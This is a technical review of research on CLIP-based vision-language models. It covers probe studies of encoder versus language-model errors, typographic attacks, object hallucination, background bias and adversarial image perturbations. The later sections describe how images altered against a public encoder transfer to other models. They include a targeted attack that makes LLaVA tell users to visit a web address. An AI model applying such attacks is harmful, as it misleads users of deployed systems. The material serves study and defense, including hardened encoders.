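In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) place probes after the encoder, after the connector and at the language model's output, and compare each probe's results with the VLM's answers. This can show where information becomes harder to read. If a probe works on the encoder's vectors but fails after the connector, the connector is the likely cause. If a probe still works at the language model's output but the answer is wrong, the fault lies in turning the vectors into words.

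### Comparing VLMs with their own encoders

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) made a wider comparison, with six tasks and four encoders. They chose questions that depend on what a picture looks like rather than on knowledge. Most of their direct readouts of the encoder need no training. In the matching tasks, for example, one image has a marked reference point and the other has four candidate points. The program picks the candidate whose encoder vector is most similar to the vector at the reference point.

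For the VLM side, they used models that join each frozen encoder to the language model Vicuna. They also gave the VLMs a blank image to see how well the models could guess. These are the results for CLIP, with the direct readout of DINOv2 for comparison:

| Task | Guessing (%) | CLIP read directly (%) | VLM with CLIP (%) | Same VLM, blank image (%) | DINOv2 read directly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
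| Match parts of similar objects | 25.0 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 53.6 |
| Match a point in two images of one scene | 25.0 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 | 81.9 |
| Which object is closer? | 50.0 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 | 88.7 |
| Match parts with the same function | 25.0 | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 | 41.1 |
| Match painting styles | 50.0 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 | 67.5 |
| Find the odd object out | 32.5 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 | 59.8 |

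The VLMs did worse than the direct readout on every task, and on most tasks they did about as well with a blank image as with the real one. They also chose particular answer letters about as often with the image as without it. Fu and colleagues conclude that the models make little use of the image on these tasks and rely on biases inherited from the language model.

To find the cause, they tried the direct readout on vectors taken from the connector and from the language model's layers. It generally still worked, so the information wasn't lost along the way. Adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt and fitting them on 1,000 examples raised accuracy only slightly, so rewording the prompt seemed unlikely to help much. They then trained the encoder, the connector or the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, changing 16.7 million parameters each time. Training the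 language model brought the largest gain on most tasks. It also increased the model's attention to the marked points, which training the other parts didn't do consistently.

The comparison somewhat favors the direct readout. In the matching tasks, a separate program locates the marked points for the readout, while the VLM has to find the points and read their letters in the picture. For the question of which object is closer, the researchers trained a decoder on depth data and gave it vectors from four encoder layers, so it could use information that may be harder to find in the single layer a VLM typically receives.

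The VLMs in the main comparison may also have been unusually weak at using images. The researchers report that only the connector was trained, so Vicuna did not adapt to visual input. This can explain part of the gap in the main comparison, but the researchers found the same kind of gap in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers trained the encoder for use in the VLM.

The results also make it harder to choose an encoder. DINOv2 had the best direct readout on five of the six tasks, but VLMs using it did not score best on any task. Comparisons of finished VLMs, like the one in *Cambrian-1*, measure how well a language model uses an encoder's vectors after a certain amount of training, so they can rank DINOv2 low even where its vectors contain more information.

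Adding DINOv2 to the first LLaVA raised its MMVP score by 11 points, so Fu and colleagues' inference that combining encoders is unlikely to fix the underlying problem is too strong as a general rule. A language model that uses image vectors poorly can still benefit when those vectors make a visual difference more obvious.

### How many errors are utilization failures?

The probe studies show that language models sometimes fail to use available visual information, but not what share of a VLM's errors this causes. Veikherman and colleagues estimated that share for the CLIP-based LLaVA-1.6-7B (LLaVA-NeXT) and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They asked multiple-choice questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs, in which annotators had outlined objects and recorded their attributes.

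The VELens probe examines the visual tokens inside the language model. In both VLMs, these tokens come before the question and each token can take in information only from earlier ones, so they depend on the image alone. At every layer, VELens applies the matrix that the language model normally uses at the end to score possible next words. This gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary for each visual token. For a token from a yellow car, "yellow" may rank above other colours.

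For an attribute, the score of one visual token is the fraction of competing words that rank below the correct one. With eleven colours and four spellings of each (with and without a capital letter or a leading space), "yellow" has 40 competitors, which are the spellings of the other ten colours. If the best spelling of "yellow" ranks above 30 of them, the score is 0.75. The method averages these scores over the object's region to get one number per layer. A small classifier, trained on attributes that annotators marked as present or absent, then classifies these numbers as evidence for the correct answer or not.

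A second probe checks whether the model has located the object. The researchers count an error as a utilization failure only if they find evidence for both the object and its attribute. The best version of the combined probe, which uses attention to locate the object, reached an ROC-AUC of 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen. ROC-AUC measures how well the probe ranks attributes that are present above those that are absent, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

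The combined probe found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since a probe can miss evidence or be misled, the researchers also derived bounds for the true share $\mu$ of utilization failures. They applied the probe to two altered versions of each image, one with noise over the object and one with everything around the object blurred. The bounds are

$$1-\frac{m}{m_-}\;\le\;\mu\;\le\;\frac{d}{d_+}$$

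Here $d$ is the share of errors in which the probe detects the evidence in the original image, and $m = 1-d$ is the share in which the probe misses it. The share of misses after adding noise is $m_-$, and the share of detections after blurring the surroundings is $d_+$.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a VLM gives 200 wrong answers, and the probe detects the evidence in 160 of them and misses it in 40. With noise over the objects it misses it in 120, and with blurred surroundings it detects it in 170. Then $m = 0.2$, $m_- = 0.6$, $d = 0.8$ and $d_+ = 0.85$, so

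$$1-\frac{0.2}{0.6}\approx 0.67\;\le\;\mu\;\le\;\frac{0.8}{0.85}\approx 0.94$$

The lower bound assumes that the probe finds nothing in at least 60% of the true representation failures, as it does with the noisy images. The probe found nothing in only 40 errors, so there can be at most about 67 representation failures (40 / 0.6), which leaves at least 133 utilization failures. The upper bound similarly assumes that the probe detects at least 85% of the true utilization failures.

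For the real models, the lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The upper bound rules out little. Blurring the surroundings hardly changed the probe's results, raising its detection rate on LLaVA's errors from 86.5% to 88.8%.

### How solid are the estimates?

The bounds depend on an assumption that nobody can check directly, because the true representation failures are unknown. It could fail if the probe picks up indirect clues. For example, the visual tokens for a banana may rank "yellow" highly because bananas are usually yellow, even if the encoder lost the colour of this one. Noise over the banana removes that clue by hiding the fruit as well as its colour. The probe would then fail to find evidence more often in the noisy images than in real representation failures, and the lower bound would be too high.

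The reported figures imply that $m_-$ was about 0.69 for LLaVA and 0.77 for Qwen. If the probe actually detected nothing in only 40% of real representation failures, the lower bound on the share of errors that are utilization failures would fall to 61% for LLaVA and 25% for Qwen. The conclusion that most errors are of this kind is therefore more robust for LLaVA, which uses the CLIP encoder.

The answer categories may also inflate the estimates. Veikherman and colleagues merged 20 shape labels into five options, so the correct answer for an octagonal or diamond-shaped object is "triangular". They also count beige as white and silver as gray. A probe trained on these labels can learn these conventions, but the VLM is given only the list of options. If the VLM answers "round" for an octagonal sign and the probe predicts "triangular", the method records a utilization failure, even though the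 VLM may have used the image sensibly.

A further experiment gives the probe some independent support. The researchers multiplied the language model's attention weight on the object's region by about 7.4 before rescaling. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found the evidence and 12% of those in which it hadn't, but it also made 4.7% of the previously correct answers wrong. The probe appears to identify errors that are easier to fix without a new encoder, though about three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained. The 12% suggests that the probe also misses some usable evidence, although some of those corrections may be luck.

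*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It reports that models answer more accurately, without any training, when the image is masked to highlight the regions their deep layers already attend to. The method helped models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families, so poor use of visual evidence isn't specific to one encoder.

The main limit of the estimates is the narrow range of questions behind them. The study asks about colour, material and shape, which are all properties of a single object, and colour is the visual pattern that CLIP-family models handle best in MMVP-VLM. It has no questions about which way something faces, how many objects there are or where one is relative to another. Veikherman and colleagues point out that finding evidence for a cat and a dog separately doesn't establish that the cat is to the left of the dog. A probe for such relations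 would have to examine several regions together. The 84.4% figure therefore can't be applied to the errors that MMVP was built to expose.

### Information that a probe finds and a language model can't read

The language model may never have learned to use information that a probe can extract. In the circle experiment, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained a probe on circles very close together, and it also worked perfectly on circles further apart. When they trained it on the wider spacing, it did poorly on the close circles. The probe needed difficult training examples to make the finer distinction, and a VLM's training may include few or no questions about such small gaps.

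It is then partly a matter of convention whether to blame the encoder for storing the fact in an awkward form or the language model for not learning to use it. Fu and colleagues' training experiment avoids this problem by comparing the effects of changing each part. On most of their tasks, changing the language model helped more. But they trained each model on the same task they tested it on, so the result doesn't show that general training would bring the same gain.

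Probes can also succeed without relying on the picture. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites evidence that they can overstate how much a VLM's internal vectors reflect the image, unless researchers repeat the test without the image. Veikherman and colleagues ran a partial check. When they covered the object with very strong noise, their probe's detection rate on LLaVA's errors fell from 86.5% to 10.4%, so most of its detections depended on what was in the object's region. But the noise hid all of the object's features at once, so the check can't rule out that the probe used indirect clues like the banana's usual colour.

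Researchers understand less well why a language model would fail to use readable visual information. *Seen but Unsaid* cites findings that VLMs judge whether two things look the same partly by the names they would give them, and that counting errors arise when the model converts visual information into number words. Both problems would be worst when a visual difference has no obvious name. They would also explain why comparing patch vectors directly can match two points that the VLM can't.

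### Weak features and the language model's contribution

The language model can also make up for weaknesses in the encoder's output. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied three VLMs with CLIP encoders by switching off parts of self-attention, the step in which the vectors in a sequence exchange information. They found that CLIP's vectors normally contain semantic information that the language model can use immediately. When the visual vectors contained less information about their surroundings, the language model could largely add that information itself and recover the lost performance.

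This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality. If the patch on a dog's muzzle no longer includes information about the rest of the dog, the other patches still do. The language model receives all the patches and can combine their information in its own layers, but it could not recover a detail that the encoder had dropped from every patch. A probe that takes one vector at a time may fail on facts that the language model can assemble from many, so a failed probe doesn't prove a representation failure.

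### Where the encoder does lose information

Some errors appear to originate in the encoding. Veikherman and colleagues estimate that 15.6% of LLaVA's errors and 30.0% of Qwen's are representation failures, and their lower bounds allow for up to 22.5% and 39.0%. Qwen's higher share doesn't show that its encoder is worse. If a model makes 84 utilization errors and 16 representation errors, and better training halves the utilization errors, the representation share rises from 16% to 28% even though the encoder hasn't changed.

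Answers read directly from CLIP's vectors are also often wrong. In Fu and colleagues' tests, matching a point across two images of the same scene succeeded 53.2% of the time with CLIP's vectors and 81.9% with DINOv2's. On matching parts with the same function, CLIP scored 29.5%, hardly better than guessing, so even a language model that made full use of this readout would usually fail. A more elaborate readout method might extract more from CLIP, but on these tasks the relevant differences are at least much harder to find in its vectors than in DINOv2's.

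CLIP also represents three-dimensional structure poorly. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024) tested how well the vectors from frozen image models represent the depth and orientation of surfaces, and whether they match across views. DINOv2 did well on depth and surface orientation, while models trained on images and text, such as CLIP, did very poorly overall. This is consistent with CLIP's 85.2% on the question of which object is closer. That question needs only a rough ordering of two objects, which an encoder can preserve while losing the finer shape of a surface.

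## Do misread text, invented objects and background cues also come from the encoder?

The encoder contributes to at least one of these three faults, the invented objects. When researchers replaced the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 with one retrained to notice absent objects, the vision-language model (VLM) reported fewer objects that weren't there. A similar swap didn't make LLaVA-1.5 any better at ignoring misleading written words. Studies have found that background cues mislead both encoders and VLMs, but haven't traced the fault from one to the other.

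If CLIP and a VLM share a fault, that is only weak evidence that the encoder causes the VLM's fault, because the language model or the training data could produce the same errors. The evidence is somewhat better if VLMs with worse encoders also do worse. The best test is to change only the encoder, retrain the VLM in the same way and compare the answers.

### Written words that override the object

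CLIP can mistake an object for whatever is named by a word written next to it. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, by a team at OpenAI led by Goh (2021), revealed this weakness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP took an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note for an iPod, and a dog for a pizza when the word "pizza" was in the picture. OpenAI attributed these mistakes to training on images and text together, which does favour learning to read.

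Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, measured the effect on 1,162 photographs, each showing an object beside an unrelated handwritten word. They also made a copy of each photograph with the word covered. CLIP-family models chose between the object's name and the written word by cosine similarity, and VLMs chose between the same two options in a multiple-choice question, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

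| Model | Image encoder | Word covered (% correct) | Word visible (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | itself | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| CLIPA ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | itself | 99.6 | 74.8 |
| SigLIP So400m, 384 pixels | itself | 99.7 | 85.4 |
| LLaVA-Llama3-8B | OpenAI CLIP | 98.1 | 39.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | OpenAI CLIP | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | OpenAI CLIP | 98.9 | 58.0 |
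| LLaVA-1.6-34B | OpenAI CLIP | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | SigLIP | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | SigLIP | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 99.5 | 96.8 |

OpenAI's encoder chose the written word in about two-thirds of the photographs. The average drop across 99 CLIP-family models was 26 points. Model size made no clear difference, but training data did. Ten encoders of one design (ViT-B/16), trained on different data, scored between 68% and 92% with the word visible.

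One of those ten training sets contained only image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as similar. The encoder trained on it scored 71.2%, compared with 88.7% for the one trained on the unfiltered collection. An encoder can apparently pick up the weakness of OpenAI's CLIP through the choice of training data, without sharing any of its weights. A small drop isn't always a good sign. Some encoders trained on very little data scored about 74% whether or not the word was visible, probably because they couldn't read it.

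Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that the smaller VLMs do badly because their encoders are weak, especially OpenAI's. The table supports this only in part. All four LLaVA models use the same OpenAI encoder, yet their scores range from 39.5% to 84.9%. The 34-billion-parameter model could hardly do so well if the written word had erased the object from the encoder's output. Gemma 3 12B has the opposite problem. It scored 52.0%, while SigLIP on its own scored 85.4%, so something after the encoder seems to add errors. (Gemma's version of SigLIP takes larger images and may have different weights.)

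The researchers also changed only the encoder, training LLaVA-1.5-7B with CLIPA, a CLIP variant that takes less compute to train. They compared it with the original LLaVA-1.5, which uses OpenAI's encoder. On its own, CLIPA loses 25 points when the word is visible, while OpenAI's encoder loses 65. Inside LLaVA-1.5, the losses were similar. The CLIPA version fell 44.2 points, from 89.7% to 45.5%, and the original fell 42.5 points, from 97.2% to 54.7%.

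This was a small trial with one language model and no adjustment of the training settings. The CLIPA version also did worse on photographs without a visible word and on general tests, so the encoder may have been a poor fit for LLaVA's training method. Westerhoff and colleagues cite another experiment in which an encoder trained to withstand computed perturbations did make LLaVA more resistant to misleading text. The encoder can therefore matter, but good results in CLIP's matching don't guarantee good answers from a VLM, possibly because the matching uses the summary token while LLaVA uses the patch tokens.

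The main alternative explanation is that learning to read text in images may lead a VLM's language model to favor a legible word over the object beside it. Reading skill alone doesn't explain the errors, because the largest LLaVA model reads text best and is the hardest to mislead. Adding a warning about misleading text to the question made little difference.

### Objects that are not there

Object hallucination means reporting an object that isn't in the picture. *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tested for it in CLIP without a language model attached. The test, OHD-Caps, has 1,500 images, each with one correct caption and 27 wrong ones. For each image, GPT-4 wrote 21 of the wrong captions by inserting one to three absent objects, including ones that often appear alongside those in the picture.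 It wrote the other six by removing or altering something in the correct caption.

A model succeeds on an image only if it scores the correct caption above all 27 others, so random guessing would succeed on 3.6% of images. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 succeeded on 19.0%, its 336-pixel version on 23.3% and SigLIP So400m on 39.6%. The task is strict enough that a model that scored the correct caption above each wrong one 95% of the time would succeed on only $0.95^{27} \approx 25\%$ of images, if the comparisons were independent.

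The team then retrained CLIP on 16,000 other images with wrong captions of the same kind. They added these captions to the contrastive loss, along with a penalty whenever the correct caption did not score higher than a wrong one by a set margin. The 336-pixel model's score rose from 23.3% to 88.8%, but its accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs without further training fell from 76.6% to 72.8%.

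To see whether this changed a VLM's answers, Liu and colleagues put the retrained image encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and trained the VLM again with its usual settings. They tested it on an extended version of POPE, which asks whether a named object is in the image. The right answer is "yes" half the time. These are the results with LoRA training:

| Source of images | Correct, original encoder (%) | Correct, retrained encoder (%) | "Yes" answers, original (%) | "Yes" answers, retrained (%) |
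|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85.7 | 88.3 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| Flickr30K | 74.4 | 82.8 | 72.5 | 52.9 |
| NoCaps | 76.7 | 82.6 | 65.6 | 52.3 |

The retraining used images from COCO and Flickr30K but none from NoCaps, so the gain carries over to new images. On NoCaps, the published figures imply that LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "yes" for about 20% of absent objects, down from 39%. It also missed 15% of the objects that were present, up from 8%. Free descriptions improved much less. On CHAIR, which counts invented objects in longer descriptions, the main score fell only from 58.2 to 56.8 (lower is better).

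This is the best evidence that any of the three faults passes from the encoder to the answers. It lacks a comparison with an encoder retrained on the same images with only their correct captions, so some of the gain could come from the extra training rather than from learning to reject absent objects.

Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, dispute that the encoder is the main cause. They left CLIP unchanged and altered only how it scores captions. For a caption $c$ with nouns $n_1, \dots, n_N$, their score averages the similarity $s$ of the image to the whole caption and to each noun separately:

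$$\frac{s(c)+s(n_1)+\dots+s(n_N)}{N+1}$$

If a caption mentions a car that isn't in the picture, the low similarity for "car" pulls the average down. With this score, CLIP's accuracy on the COCO part of OHD-Caps rose from 22.6% to 62.2%, and on the NoCaps part from 12.4% to 46.6%. The image vectors were unchanged, so they already contained much of the needed information, which CLIP failed to use when comparing a whole caption with an image.

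Oh and Hwang also found that the retraining changed the text vectors of correct and wrong captions in different ways. Part of the rise to 88.8% may therefore come from a better text encoder, which LLaVA does not use. But LLaVA's answers improved even though it received only the retrained image encoder. Retraining may have made it easier for the language model to extract from the image vectors which objects are present, even where the original vectors already contained that information.

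Two of their other arguments are weaker. First, they cite a fall in LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on COCO from 85.4% to 81.2% with the retrained encoder when all of the language model's weights were trained. The 81.2% is probably a misprint, because the other figures in the same column imply about 88%. Second, they cite results from their own LLaVA models, which were trained only to connect the encoder to the language model, not to follow instructions. These models mostly scored near 50% on POPE, which is close to guessing, so their results reveal little about the encoder.

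Invented objects also have causes outside the encoder. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (2024) attributes them to associations that models learn between things that often appear together in training data. The language model and its instruction training also matter. The first LLaVA scored only about 50% on POPE even with the 336-pixel CLIP encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses, while LLaVA-1.5 scored 86%. VLMs also invent objects when their encoders were trained without captions. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, VLMs with two such encoders, DINOv2 and Pixio, scored about as high on POPE as one with OpenAI's CLIP.

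### Background cues

A model may recognise an animal partly by its usual surroundings. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested this by having CLIP classify the same birds against different backgrounds. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, looked for the same effect in natural photographs. They collected animal photographs from the nature website iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and kept the animals for which a small CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. Their test, CounterAnimal, has about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The small CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

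| Model | Names to choose from | Usual background (% correct) | Unusual background (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 1,000 | 86.4 | 73.1 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/16 | 1,000 | 73.1 | 56.6 |
| DFN ViT-L/14 | 1,000 | 90.8 | 80.6 |
| ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels | 1,000 | 85.0 | 75.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20 | 40.1 | 30.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 20 | 48.0 | 39.7 |

Every CLIP model that Wang and colleagues tested did worse on unusual backgrounds. Larger models and those trained on carefully filtered data lost less accuracy, but adding more data alone didn't reliably help. They also report that classifiers trained on ImageNet labels lose less than comparable CLIP models, though the test favours those classifiers because the team selected animals and backgrounds that caused trouble for a CLIP model. *From What to How* (2025) used different tests and found the opposite,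 that CLIP resists misleading visual cues better than linear classifiers do.

Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified case, that contrastive training can teach encoders to rely on backgrounds. In this case, each image has one feature from the object and one from the background, and the two nearly always match the same caption during training. If the background feature is strong enough, the encoders link it to the caption and misclassify at least about half of the images whose background doesn't match the object. In a related experiment with coloured backgrounds, CLIP's loss gave no more protection than ordinary classifier training, so CLIP's training doesn't prevent reliance on backgrounds, and other kinds of training can also produce it.

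Backgrounds don't explain the whole drop on CounterAnimal. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) repeated the test with the animal isolated from its surroundings, and the gaps for two strong CLIP models were still about 10 and 6 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that photographs in the two groups also differ in viewpoint and animal size, and that confusion between similar species adds to the errors. The waterbird result avoids some of these problems because the birds stay the same.

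LLaVA-1.5 also loses about 10 points of accuracy on unusual backgrounds, and MiniGPT-4 loses about 8. Their losses aren't directly comparable with CLIP's, because they chose from 20 names instead of 1,000 and were much less accurate even on usual backgrounds, where LLaVA-1.5 named only 40.1% of the animals correctly.

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) searched automatically for background cues that affect VLMs' answers. GPT-4 lists things that often appear with an object, such as a road with a fire hydrant, and an object detector sorts photographs by whether they contain the cue. The VLM is then tested on whether it detects the object in each group. GPT-4o-mini recognised objects in COCO photographs 88.0% of the time when the cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. Llama 3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse.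 In streets without a hydrant, it reported one seven times as often as in random images.

These results are closer to worst cases than to averages, because the method keeps the cue with the largest effect for each object. They also connect background cues with invented objects, since the same street that helps a model recognise a hydrant can make it report one that isn't there. The language model could cause both effects, because it has learned from text that hydrants stand on streets.

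Hosseini and colleagues report that the encoder's vectors show the same bias without the language model, so the encoder probably contributes. They also removed the image tokens that covered an object, and the VLMs still often answered that it was present. The language model may be filling in what it expects, but the remaining tokens may also still contain traces of the object, because a CLIP-type encoder mixes information between patches. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train the same VLM on two encoders that differ in how much they rely on backgrounds, then compare the two versions' answers about identical objects in different settings.

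## Does an image altered to fool one encoder fool every model that uses it?

An image altered to mislead one encoder can also mislead vision-language models built on it, but not all of them. How often it does so varies widely, even between models with the same encoder. Such an image seems more likely to mislead a model that uses the encoder's exact weights than one that uses a different encoder from the same family. Replacing the encoder with one retrained to resist such changes blocks nearly all images altered against the original. But images altered against one retrained encoder often mislead others retrained from the same CLIP weights.

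### Small changes and partial access

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a model err. Researchers usually limit how far each colour value may move. If $x$ is the original image and $z$ the altered one, the limit is

$$\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where the left side is the largest change to any single value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so $\varepsilon = 4/255$ lets each one rise or fall by at most 4 steps, which people rarely notice. An image has so many of these values that tiny changes in a coordinated pattern can add up to a large change in the encoder's output.

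An untargeted attack succeeds if it makes the answer wrong in any way, while a targeted attack must produce an answer the attacker chose in advance. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) shows a targeted attack on LLaVA with $\varepsilon = 4/255$. LLaVA describes the original photograph as a busy city street, but responds to the altered copy by telling the user to visit a web address.

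An attacker with full access to a model can calculate how each pixel affects its answer. Without any access, the attacker has to alter the image using a different model, called the surrogate, and hope that the altered image also misleads the target. When an attack carries over from the surrogate to the target, this is called transfer.

Published encoder weights give an attacker partial access to a VLM. Even if the developer keeps the language model private, when the VLM uses OpenAI's CLIP with frozen weights, anyone can download the encoder and calculate which patch tokens an altered image will produce. Those tokens are the same for every question, and for every VLM that uses this frozen encoder, takes its output from the same layer and processes images the same way.

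An attacker who knows the patch tokens a model will receive doesn't necessarily control its answer. Unless the perturbation removes all trace of the original object from the tokens, the answer depends on how each connector and language model use what is left. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets two conditions for transfer: the altered image must change the output of the target's encoder, and that change must carry through to the answer. A shared frozen encoder ensures only that the first condition is met.

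### How researchers measure transfer

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of altered images that make the target's answer wrong. It depends heavily on the rules of the test, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They altered images on one ordinary image classifier, a ResNet-50, with seven attack methods, and gave the results to three classifiers of other designs. These are the average success rates of the method that transferred best:

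| Largest change per colour value | Any wrong label (%) | One chosen wrong label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 71.9 | 11.7 |
| 4/255 | 14.3 | 0.3 |

Wang and colleagues argue that changing pixel values by 16/255 can damage a picture enough to make many models err, even if the models share no particular weakness. They prefer untargeted attacks limited to 4/255 and count only images that every compared model handles correctly before the attack.

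Their tests also show that models with the same design don't necessarily share a weakness. They compared the ordinary ResNet-50 with one hardened by training on altered images. The simplest attack fooled the ordinary model every time, but the same images fooled the hardened one only 0.4% of the time. Images made to fool the hardened model fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time.

### Transfer between VLMs

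Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) measured transfer between complete VLMs in *Revisiting CroPA*, which reproduces an attack meant to work whatever the user asks. They altered images using full access to one VLM, keeping the changes within 16/255, and tested them on the others. The table gives untargeted success rates, averaged over four types of task.

| Images altered on | BLIP-2 (%) | InstructBLIP (%) | LLaVA (%) | OpenFlamingo (%) |
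|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | – | 51 | 30 | 14 |
| InstructBLIP | 23 | – | 13 | 6 |
| OpenFlamingo | 3 | 3 | 4 | – |

The highest transfer rate is from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP. These two have different language models but, according to Mittal and colleagues, similar CLIP encoders. The researchers report that targeted attacks also transfer notably better between models with similar encoders, such as these two, and very unevenly between other models.

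Similar encoders can't fully explain why attacks transfer, though. Images altered on InstructBLIP fooled BLIP-2 less than half as often as the reverse. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA both use OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, according to Schlarmann and colleagues, yet only 4% of the images altered on OpenFlamingo fooled LLaVA. The two may use versions of the encoder for different image sizes. The attack also works on the whole VLM, so the perturbation may exploit parts of the surrogate that the target lacks. When Mittal and colleagues also aimed the attack at the encoder's internal vectors, all nine transfer rates rose. The rate from BLIP-2 to LLaVA went from 30% to 53%, but the rate from OpenFlamingo to LLaVA reached only 10%.

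Zhang and colleagues altered images using only CLIP ViT-L/14, with pixel changes limited to 8/255, and tested whether the images spoiled the captions that three VLMs wrote. LLaVA, which is built on this encoder, was fooled most often under six of the eight attack methods. The other two VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, use encoders trained by their own developers. One of the stronger methods succeeded 46% of the time on LLaVA, 31% on Qwen2.5-VL and 32% on InternVL3, so it was still about two-thirds as successful on the VLMs that don't share CLIP's encoder. The three VLMs also have different language models, so the encoder may not account for the whole gap.

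A possible reason for the limited transfer is that models attend to different parts of an image. Zhang and colleagues ranked the patches of each image by their importance to each model and compared the top 20%. They divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. The result was 0.16 for SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14, and 0.11 for LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14. Two sets picked at random would score

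$$\frac{0.2\times 0.2}{0.2+0.2-0.2\times 0.2}\approx 0.11$$

so the patches that matter most to LLaVA match those that matter most to its encoder no better than chance. A perturbation concentrated on the encoder's favoured patches may then miss the ones LLaVA relies on. The overlap figures don't prove that this is why transfer fails, because LLaVA still receives every altered patch, and attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses.

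Even so, a VLM with a different or secret encoder can still be fooled. Zhang and colleagues also altered images using three CLIP encoders at once and tested the images on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4. The attacks succeeded 37% to 82% of the time, depending on the model and attack method. The developers haven't disclosed these models' encoders, so we can't tell from these results whether shared weights helped.

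### Does fine-tuning the encoder weaken the link?

Many developers fine-tune CLIP, which could make images altered to fool the published encoder less effective against their models. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether altered images transfer between OpenAI's CLIP and DenseCLIP, an object detector fine-tuned from it. They altered images to fool one model at a time, within a limit of 8/255, and tested them on both. They scored CLIP by how often it ranked a correct caption first, and DenseCLIP by mean average precision, which measures how accurately a detector finds and names objects.

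| Images | CLIP: right caption ranked first (%) | DenseCLIP: mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 46.2 | 24.0 |
| Altered on CLIP | 0.1 | 20.3 |
| Altered on DenseCLIP | 42.1 | 0.0 |

Each attack ruined the results of the model it was computed on but had little effect on the other. This is consistent with fine-tuning weakening the link, but the models also differ in other ways. DenseCLIP has extra parts for locating objects, and Liu and colleagues suspect that perturbations computed on it exploit features specific to that task. Finding captions also depends on CLIP's summary of the whole image, while detection depends on local detail. An attacker with access to both models can still mislead both with one image. The researchers' combined attack reduced CLIP's score to 0.2% and DenseCLIP's to 5.1.

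The result may not carry over to VLMs, because neither model includes a language model. A cleaner test would be to train the same VLM twice, once with the encoder frozen and once with it fine-tuned, and give both versions images altered to fool the published encoder. Experiments with hardened encoders come close to this test, but those encoders are fine-tuned specifically to resist the attack.

### Replacing the encoder with a hardened copy

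Schlarmann and colleagues protect a finished VLM by replacing its encoder with a copy retrained to resist perturbations. Their method, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), starts from OpenAI's weights and reduces the loss

$$L(x)=\max_{z}\,\|f(z)-f_0(x)\|^2$$

where $f$ is the encoder being trained, $f_0$ is the fixed original, and $z$ can be any image within the limit $\varepsilon$ of $x$. For each training image, the program searches for the permitted change that moves the new encoder's vector furthest from the original encoder's vector for the clean image. It then adjusts the new encoder's weights to reduce that distance. The method needs only images, without labels or captions.

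The same loss explains why the language model needs no retraining. Leaving the image unchanged is one of the permitted choices of $z$, so

$$\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|^2\le L(x)$$

If the loss is small, the new encoder gives both a clean image and its altered copy nearly the same vector that the original encoder gave the clean image. The connector and language model then receive roughly the input they were trained on. This guarantee weakens as the loss rises, and it covers only the vector used in the loss. Schlarmann and colleagues compute the loss on the single vector that CLIP compares with text, but LLaVA uses the patch tokens, so only a test on the complete VLM can show how well the replacement works.

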